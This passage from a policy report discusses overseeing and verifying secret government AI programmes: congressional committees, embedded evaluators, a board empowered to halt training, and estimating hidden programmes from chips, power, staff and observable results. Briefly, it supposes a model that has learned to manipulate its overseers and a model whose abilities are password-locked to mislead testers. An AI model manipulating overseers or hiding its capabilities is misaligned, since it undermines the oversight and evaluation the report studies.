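The Joint Committee was the strongest of these because the law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee therefore did not have to know what to ask for. In 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with a weapons scientist from Los Alamos and found American nuclear weapons under weak American control. Their warnings helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit the weapons with coded locks. But the committee also promoted the technology it supervised, pressing for more weapons and reactors.

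In her Just Security essay, Ashley Deeks suggests that Congress create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It would have a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security, so Congress would not have to relearn the subject for each inquiry. She also proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. The committee would probably help most by improving Congress's technical skill. To match the influence of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, it would need its own power over funding or legislation.

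Inspectors general can demand documents and issue subpoenas. As of 1989, according to Maroni, the Pentagon's inspector general had never claimed to be shut out of a secret programme, and the law required the Pentagon to tell Congress if that happened. GAO found that getting auditors cleared in time was harder. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that inspectors general have the expertise to test an advanced AI project's safety methods, and suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Such an official might still be easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

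Whistleblowers can see problems that no inspector has thought to look for. A 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse argues that this wording suits a leaking reactor better than an AI model, because experts disagree about how likely AI disasters are and when they might happen. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Agencies run "dissent channels" for internal disagreement, but whether the law protects people who use them is untested. In a classified programme, the person receiving the complaint would also need clearance to hear it.

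### Evaluators who work inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have company computers and offices, and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

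Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Anthropic wants evaluators to have technical expertise, financial independence, access to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

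Evaluators could fairly easily bring their expertise to a classified programme and gain access to it, though they would need security clearances and places on the access list. They could not publish their findings, so they would have to report to the defence committees. They would also need the right to take disputes over redactions to those committees without the programme's permission. Otherwise officials could suppress an unwelcome finding by classifying it.

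Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. The government already has cleared specialists at the NSA, which leads the review of new commercial models under the June executive order. But the NSA also wants to use those models, so it is a poor choice as the only judge of how classified programmes handle them. The White House is keeping the review framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy suggests publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. American export controls on encryption worked this way, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

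### A board with the power to halt a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out safeguards for a more extreme case, in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. It proposes seven safeguards:

- rules for reporting dangers quickly
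- procedures for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- separate teams for audit and for estimating risk
- an office to study rivals and plan for crises
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to automate AI research

The board is the most important of these because it could stop the work. Congress would create it by law, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise and the same access as contractors on site. Before training a large model, a team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The team would need approval again after pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model gained access to more data, systems or computing power.

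Between these votes, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly.

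The paper models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members are nuclear safety experts appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. That board can inspect nuclear weapons facilities, but the energy department does not have to accept its recommendations. The AGI board's decisions on technical safety would be binding, while the government would still decide how to use the AI and whether to negotiate with China. This separation would be hard to maintain in practice, because fear of falling behind China could affect how much risk the board accepted.

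Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so following the rules would mean delay. A government that had set up a secret project to beat a rival would be tempted to ignore the rules. Partly for this reason, the paper proposes an office for studying rivals. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The office would therefore be separate from the teams building the AI, who might overstate China's progress to justify going faster. A president in a hurry would still have little reason to ask for a board that could say no, so Congress would probably have to make the board a condition of the project's funding.

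### Capture, scarce experts and leaks

Overseers can come to share the interests of the people they oversee, a problem known as capture. This happened to the atomic committee even though it belonged to another branch of government. AI evaluators may be at greater risk. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. In a classified programme, Congress could go further by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a separate budget and replacing them after a few years. This would remove the financial motive, but evaluators could still grow sympathetic to the people whose secrets they share.

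Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Military Times reported that the Pentagon's responsible AI office was mostly unstaffed in early 2026, and an evaluator of classified AI would need both a security clearance and rare technical skills. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that even METR's six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss things.

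Krell is probably right about a complete audit, but a small team can do useful work if it focuses on the most capable models and the most dangerous uses. Some congressional staff told Maroni that secret programmes got closer attention than ordinary ones, because the few people cleared to see them studied them carefully. Outsiders could not check that claim. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations and government testing offices. New clearances take time, so Congress would need to get evaluators cleared before a crisis.

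Every additional person with access is another possible leak, which was the Pentagon's main argument in the 1980s. The B-2 shows that this risk can be overstated. Collier notes that its production required thousands of security clearances at a time when secrecy rules kept most of Congress uninformed. A few dozen overseers would add little to a workforce of that size. An AI project might have a much smaller staff, though, and a stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival the working system, which a leaked budget table would not. Evaluators can avoid most of that added risk by testing the model on the programme's own computers and never holding a copy. According to Clubic, Anthropic and METR already limit how far secrets spread by keeping the embedded team's work even from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects.

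## Estimating a hidden programme from its chips, power and staff

The main alternative to studying a secret programme's results, such as the systems it deploys, is to measure what it consumes. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a building with heavy cooling equipment, and people with rare skills. All of these leave resource signals, which are traces that outsiders may be able to detect. These signals are fairly good evidence of a programme's size, at least when it is large, but much weaker evidence of its pace, because two programmes with identical buildings can improve at very different rates.

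### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest resource to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Analysts can therefore estimate how many chips exist, subtract those whose owners they know, and treat the remainder as the most a hidden programme could have.

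Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Manufacturers had produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that analysts could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for and limit any single hidden cluster to that number.

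The subtraction supports only the 4.5 million figure, since the lower one depends on a guess about how much more tracing is possible. Both are far more than a secret programme would need. The usual unit for these comparisons is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A million H100s would finish in three days, 100,000 in a month, and 10,000 in nine and a half months. The bound can therefore rule out a secret project bigger than the whole known industry, but not one big enough to train a very capable model.

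Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell us where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, although it leaves out small sites by design. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This would keep the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing, but it would not find those already missing when tracking began.

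### Power, cooling and construction

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting the servers and network they need. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total closer to 150 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per chip, or 100 megawatts in total. A middle figure of about 130 megawatts is roughly the average draw of 100,000 American homes.

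An observer has to do this calculation backwards, from the power to the chips. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site drawing 130 megawatts could hold 87,000 to 130,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the site's computing capacity could be higher still, and an observer who didn't know the chip model could estimate it only within a broad range.

Finding the site in the first place depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what outsiders could detect at four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power:

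| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Without deliberate concealment | With deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites should find it | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites should usually find it | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | Harder still |
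| 100 | 0.1 MW | It fits in a shipping container | Harder still |

Cooling explains most of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd beside such a small building, while a one-megawatt centre can use ordinary air-cooled equipment. A smaller target also means more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

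The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is limited. It comes from one open-source project, in which a classifier identified every larger data centre in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Satellites need no help from the state they observe. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to that state's airspace. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays almost flat day and night, as a data centre's does, but a rival state would have to obtain them from the local utility. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have flat loads, and individual mining sites in the United States draw up to 500 megawatts, so a large, steady load does not by itself identify an AI programme.

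Images taken during construction can be more informative than images of the finished site. Teague and colleagues give the example of a data centre on the seabed. It would be hard to detect by its heat once it was running, but building it would require pressure hulls from known shipyards and special ships to lay its power cable. Probably only 20 or 30 ships in the world can lay such a cable, and they normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that states are less likely to hide computing power underwater than on land. Construction on land reveals less because tens of thousands of ordinary firms can do it.

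A series of dated images can also show how fast a site is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a hidden site that matched the record and then stopped growing would have an eighth of the record capacity 21 months later. Comparing a site's growth with this trend can help show whether a state is keeping up in hardware, but not what its engineers are doing with it.

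### Staff and informants

A covert programme's staff are sometimes easier to find than its buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are complying with a ban on certain AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects and ranked roughly by priority. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, interviews with researchers, and international inspections. The other three are public orders from leaders to obey the ban, lie detectors and sting operations.

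The number of people to watch may be manageable. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. An intelligence agency could search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and talk to researchers and people close to them. As a model for encouraging whistleblowers, Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

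Technicians, as well as scientists, could be sources. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Fixing them often means unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand, so a large cluster needs people on site who know it exists, even if they aren't told what it is for.

Several of these methods assume that an agreement has made the secret research illegal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors can interview staff, and states can demand inspections at short notice, though none has yet done so. An ordinary classified programme breaks no agreement, so foreign inspectors would have no right to enter. An employee who described it to a foreign government would probably be committing a serious crime. Outsiders would have to rely on conventional spying, leaks and clues such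 as job advertisements.

Small research teams are much harder to find. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. AI could also make staffing an even less reliable clue to a hidden programme, because if models do most of the research, the programme can expand without hiring, and copies of a model are harder to trace than people.

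### Why the same chips can produce different progress

A programme can get more from its chips by improving its methods, for example with better training data or a more efficient model design. One way to express this is as effective compute:

effective compute = physical operations × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves, relative to some starting year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it rises about sixfold a year. Outsiders can estimate how many operations a programme performs from its chips and power, but its efficiency depends on code and data they cannot see.

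Suppose two hidden programmes each double their chips in a year, while the first makes its methods three times as efficient and the second makes them six times as efficient. Effective compute grows sixfold in the first and twelvefold in the second, but satellite images and electricity records would show the same expansion at both. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so it makes sense to compare the programmes on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the added chips account for 39% of the first programme's growth and 28% of the second's. Better methods account for the rest, which is in line with the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* that perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress comes from algorithms.

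Efficiency gains also make a given capability easier to hide each year. The table assumes a 100-day training run, H100s working at 40% of their peak, 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a steady sixfold gain:

| | Operations needed for the same result | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 6 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1 MW |

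A project that satellites should find today would thus shrink to the size of a hospital's cooling plant in two years. That estimate is for reproducing today's capability, and the frontier will have moved on by then. The decline may also be less steady than the table shows, because some of the most important efficiency gains differ between small and large scales.

A hidden programme gets these gains only if it discovers or copies them, and copying is often easier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly by training on American models' outputs and partly by reusing methods that American labs have already proved. A classified programme could read the same papers and hire from the same companies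 while publishing nothing itself. Its pace would then depend partly on outside research, which its electricity use does not reflect.

A developer's pretraining compute can fall while its models improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. An observer who judged OpenAI by the size of its pretraining runs would have thought it was going backwards. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that companies had begun to improve models by other means, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Longer reasoning also uses chips, but it can raise capability without a larger pretraining run.

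### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders have had to use this sort of estimation on them. They got a chance to check their estimates on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute than that. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities.

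In an earlier correction, recorded by Willison (2025), Anthropic told a writer that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the outside observer Vladimir Nesov revised his figures within a day. He had assumed that training the Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, but now thought it was nearer 25,000. He had much more to work with than anyone watching a secret programme would, because Anthropic sells the models and he could compare their prices with the cost of the hardware needed to run them.

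An error of a factor of two in a programme's compute is tolerable when estimating its capability level. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, halving the compute sets a programme back about as much as falling five months behind in its methods. But an error of five months is very large when estimating pace over a single year. The errors might cancel out if an observer made the same mistake at the start and end of the year, but there is no reason to expect that when the chips and methods are both changing.

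Anthropic's total spending would have been a poor guide as well. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for answering customers' questions, so a secret programme with few users could spend far less in total and still afford a training run of the same size.

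According to the LessWrong post, the disclosure was very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov was less sure. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. If the most dangerous capabilities still need the largest runs, monitoring large clusters will remain useful for longer. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A programme with very few chips would struggle to test new methods, however good its staff, so the number of chips still puts some limit on what it could discover for itself.

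The disclosure makes some proposed limits look too high. Koopmanschap and Barten found four treaty proposals with a firm ceiling on training compute. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed, though both would license or monitor smaller runs from 10²⁵ upwards. Anthropic has also recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A lower threshold covers more models but requires inspectors to find smaller facilities.

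### Secret work in known data centres

A classified programme may run in a commercial data centre rather than a secret building. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and all of them own large data centres. If one of them rented chips to a secret training project, analysts would still count those chips among the 15.7 million with known owners. The bound of a million chips on hidden clusters would not cover the project, because analysts would know the cluster existed but not what it was used for.

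A hidden programme could draw on plenty of computing capacity outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even with the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the leading developers probably use less than half, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Most of the rest is presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but satellite images can't confirm that.

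Inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing. They could station people and cameras on site, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these checks to be enough if every chip is in a monitored facility, with shutting the site down as a last resort. They do not consider whether a state would agree to them, and a defence ministry would have obvious reasons to refuse inspectors access to machines that process its secrets.

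Auditing the companies might be more acceptable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the purpose and chip-hours of all their computing work and publish a breakdown. They concede that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

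## The argument that results reveal pace

Chips and electricity are a poor guide to how fast a hidden programme is improving. National technical means have limited ability to detect software violations or determined concealment, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Results might be a better guide. A more capable model should let its owner do things it could not do before, and outsiders could date each feat as it appeared. If the feats grew harder every few months, outsiders could conclude, without seeing a test score, that the programme was advancing quickly.

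The argument needs five premises:

1. A rise in capability produces effects outside the programme.
2. Outsiders can detect those effects.
3. They can attribute the effects to that programme, and to its AI.
4. The disclosure lag, which is the time between a programme gaining a capability and outsiders seeing a result of it, is known or at least stable.
5. The evidence arrives in time to act on it.

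### Effects, and who would notice them

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to deploy powerful AI systems widely because the economic benefits could be massive. They think outsiders could then judge a system's approximate capability fairly easily, from its effect on the economy, from how much work it had automated, or by trying it themselves. This is convincing for a system with millions of users, because a country could not run its factories and tax offices on a new model without anyone noticing.

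The most valuable use of a secret model may be to build the next one. A model that writes training code and designs experiments speeds up its own programme without producing anything outsiders can see. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an AI system's wider effects could be delayed if its owner used it only inside one organisation, such as for AI research. This is a problem for the argument that results reveal pace, because a programme that used all its AI for research might have both the fastest pace and the fewest visible results.

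Companies already use models internally that the public cannot try. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says outsiders cannot reliably tell which systems these are or what they can do, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a model may stay inside its developer for its entire life. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. The interviewees also named pressures towards openness, including the wish to sell products, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. At least the first two are weaker in a classified programme, which has no customers to win over and can prosecute people who leak.

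Effects can also level off while capability keeps rising. Suppose better software cuts a missile's average miss from 20 metres to two, and the remaining error comes from the fins and the satellite signal. A far more capable model would not improve its accuracy, and anyone judging the programme by its missiles would think the programme had stalled. A government may also choose not to use the capability it has.

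How easily outsiders can detect an effect varies greatly by field. Weapons are the easiest, since missiles and drones leave wreckage and radar tracks, and states already watch each other's tests. Scientific findings are visible if someone publishes them, but a defence laboratory may have good reason not to. With intelligence analysis, outsiders see at most the decision that followed, such as a troop movement.

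Cyber operations are the hardest to detect because the victim may never discover a successful intrusion. Scher and Thiergart single out cyber operations and AI development as two important uses that intelligence agencies might miss, and both are among the uses that worry governments most. A state with a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos would want to exploit those flaws secretly.

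Even an open programme's progress can surprise outsiders. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models, released R1 in January 2025, having built it for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). It is unclear how much the intelligence agencies had known.

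### Tracing an effect to a secret programme

Suppose a country's hackers used five previously unknown software flaws last year and 20 this year. They may have a better AI model, or they may have hired more people, bought flaws from a broker, or started using flaws they had been saving. Even if the attack code showed signs of AI authorship, the AI might be a commercial model that anyone can rent.

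Armed forces buy so much of their AI that a classified programme's results may depend on a commercial model, which makes the programme's own pace much harder to judge. If an American agency does something new with a model from one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, the result is better evidence of the supplier's pace than of the agency's. An observer would need to know which model the agency used, whether anyone had trained it further, and how much the people working with it contributed.

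Baker and colleagues doubt that outsiders could quickly tell whether an economic, scientific or military advance came from ordinary work, from AI that an agreement allowed, or from AI that it banned. If a weapons laboratory announces a better heat-resistant alloy, for example, its chemists may have found it after ten years of trying, or a model may have proposed it last month, and the alloy would be the same either way. The source of an intelligence success is even harder to identify. A government that moves its troops the day before a surprise attack may have been warned by a very capable model or a well-placed spy, and it would be glad if its rival guessed wrong.

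A pattern across several fields would be more persuasive than any single feat. If a country made sudden advances in hacking, materials and drone coordination within a few months, a general-purpose model would be a reasonable explanation, because hiring more hackers, for example, would not improve materials. A large increase in the defence budget could also lift several fields at once. Scher and Thiergart see room for research on such patterns and point to work on "observational scaling laws", which estimate how general capability relates to performance on particular tasks by comparing many existing models. Applying this to a secret programme would be much harder, since outsiders would have only a handful of results, mostly ones the programme had been unable or unwilling to hide.

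### Proposals to watch the effects

Both verification reports are about checking whether states are keeping to an international agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart list several ways to monitor capability through deployment and its effects, and give each a rough feasibility rating and an estimate of how long it would take to develop:

| What to monitor | Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
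| AI systems in open use | Economic effects, automation and direct testing | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Secret AI systems | Hacking into the project | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Military capabilities | Ordinary intelligence gathering | High | Under 1 year |
| Weapons production | Inspectors at military factories | High | 2–4 years |
| Economic returns from AI | Public discussion, scientific studies and financial data | High | 1–2 years |
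| Automation | Records of robot production and distribution, with some inspections | High | 1–2 years |

The ratings are for how feasible each method is, not how much it would reveal about a secret model. Intelligence agencies can count a rival's missiles with methods they already have, but the count is only loosely related to the quality of the rival's AI. Monitoring automation should work better, because robots are useful only when a country installs them in large numbers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that secret systems used only internally are harder to assess than deployed ones. For those they turn to spies, whistleblowers, interviews and accidental leaks, which are ways to learn about a programme directly instead of inferring its capability from results.

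Baker and colleagues are more sceptical of evidence from effects. They set out six main layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. They class public information about economic, scientific or military effects as a supplement to these layers, along with satellite images, because they consider each supplement either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around.

They also explain why testing a country's public AI products would not be enough. The tests would miss systems that were never released, such as one running cyberattacks, and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and fake the answers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a developer could lock a model's best abilities behind a password. An outsider testing such a model would learn only the minimum the country could do, which might be well below its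 actual capability.

### When the disclosure lag changes

Even if outsiders could detect every important result, attribute it correctly and score it on an agreed index, they would still see the programme after a lag. If the lag is D months, an observer today sees the level the programme had reached D months ago.

Between two observations, time moves on by Δt and the lag changes by ΔD. The observer therefore sees only Δt − ΔD of the programme's progress. If the programme gains r points a year, the measured pace is:

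measured pace = r × (1 − ΔD/Δt)

If the lag is constant, ΔD is zero and the measured pace is correct. A programme that gains 30 points a year and always reveals its results nine months late will look 22.5 points less capable than it is, but outsiders will get its pace right, although they will learn of any change in pace nine months late. This is the best support for the argument from results, because outsiders can measure pace without knowing how long the lag is, as long as it stays the same.

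If the lag grows, the programme looks slower than it is. Suppose that it grows from three months to nine over a year. Then ΔD/Δt is one half, and a programme gaining 30 points a year appears to gain only 15. If its pace had been 15 before, outsiders would miss the fact that it had doubled. In this invented case the pace rises from 15 to 30 in month 9:

| Month | Lag | Level outsiders see | True level | Gap |
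|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 100 | 103.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 3 months | 115 | 122.5 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 9 months | 130 | 152.5 | 22.5 |

The observer records a 15-point gain in each year and reports steady progress, even though the hidden lead triples in the second year.

A shrinking lag makes the measured pace faster than the true pace. This explains the apparent surge in the earlier example, where a military went from running year-old models to month-old ones and its measured gain was 12 × (1 + 11/12) = 23 points. If the lag grows by a full year every year, as happens when a programme stops revealing anything new, the measured pace is zero however fast the programme is advancing.

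The lag between a model's first internal use and its release can change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that the internal period has since shortened. It cites GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before release, although OpenAI may have been testing it for longer.

A classified programme's lag could change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new minister, a war or a stricter security office. It would be more damaging to the argument if the pace itself changed the lag. Officials have a strong reason to tighten secrecy after a breakthrough, so the lag may grow just as progress speeds up. These errors would not average out over many programmes, because they would all make fast programmes look slower.

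Outsiders who can put a limit on the lag can still learn something. Say they are confident that it is never longer than 12 months, and they measure a pace of 15 points a year. The lag can't have grown or shrunk by more than 12 months in total, however long they have been watching. If the true pace was steady, it must lie within these ranges:

| Period of observation | Lowest possible pace | Highest possible pace |
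|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 | No limit |
| 3 years | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| 5 years | 12.5 | 18.75 |

Results are therefore a much better guide to a programme's average pace over several years than to whether it sped up last year. Scoring errors make short-term estimates even less reliable. If each of two scores could be wrong by five points in either direction, a measured gain of 15 points in a year could reflect a true gain of anywhere from five to 25, even with a constant lag.

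### Evidence that comes too late

How soon evidence is needed depends on what it is for. A legislature deciding whether a programme has been worth its budget can wait for a five-year average, but a government that wants to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage needs evidence sooner.

The best-known proposal of the second kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. They argued that a major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into a permanent advantage, and that this threat would deter both sides. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics. For the threat to work, each side needs to know roughly how far the other has got.

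Barnett and Scher describe the timing problem in terms of breakout time, meaning how long a country would need to advance secretly past the permitted level. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. For evidence from results, this means that

disclosure lag + time to analyse + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose the first telling result appears six months after a breakout attempt begins, analysts need two months to agree on what it means, and governments need three more to act. The response then comes 11 months after the attempt began. If the breakout takes eight months, the rival succeeds just as the analysts reach agreement. Baker and colleagues make the same point about forbidden AI, whose effects might become evident only once it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

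AI Frontiers describes the choice facing a government that suspects a rival has made a breakthrough. It can wait for better evidence and risk acting too late, or attack a project that may be harmless. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, which gives both a reason to strike first. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the more basic difficulty that the limits a rival must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor. Even prompt evidence is of little use without agreement on what counts as crossing them.

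Barnett and Scher suggest that states could let each other see more, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. They also suggest that states could slow breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Both would help, but a state that accepted either would give up much of its secrecy or its computing power. Its rivals would then have much less need to infer its progress from results.

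### What silence is worth

Outsiders watching for a secret programme will usually see nothing. This is some evidence that no programme exists, and it is stronger the more likely they would have been to notice a real one.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret model well ahead of the public frontier. If the model exists, the rival will have five occasions to use it over the next year. On each occasion, there is a 75% chance that the use has an effect outside the programme, a 50% chance that outsiders detect that effect, and a 40% chance that they then attribute it correctly. The chance of all three happening on a given occasion is therefore 15%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

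If the five chances are independent, the probability of seeing nothing despite a real programme is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The analyst can then update with Bayes' rule:

probability after silence = (0.20 × 0.44) / (0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80) ≈ 10%

Out of 100 such cases, 20 would have a programme, and about nine of those would stay silent. The 80 without a programme would all be silent too, so about nine of the 89 silent cases would have a programme. A year of silence therefore halves the analyst's estimated probability of a programme, from 20% to about 10%. If the chance of detection were halved to 7.5% per occasion, the estimate would fall only to about 14%.

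The assumption of independence matters about as much as the detection rate:

| Chances of detection, if the programme exists | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent chances of 15% | 44% | 10% |
| Five independent chances of 7.5% | 68% | 14% |
| Five chances of 15% that all succeed or fail together | 85% | 18% |
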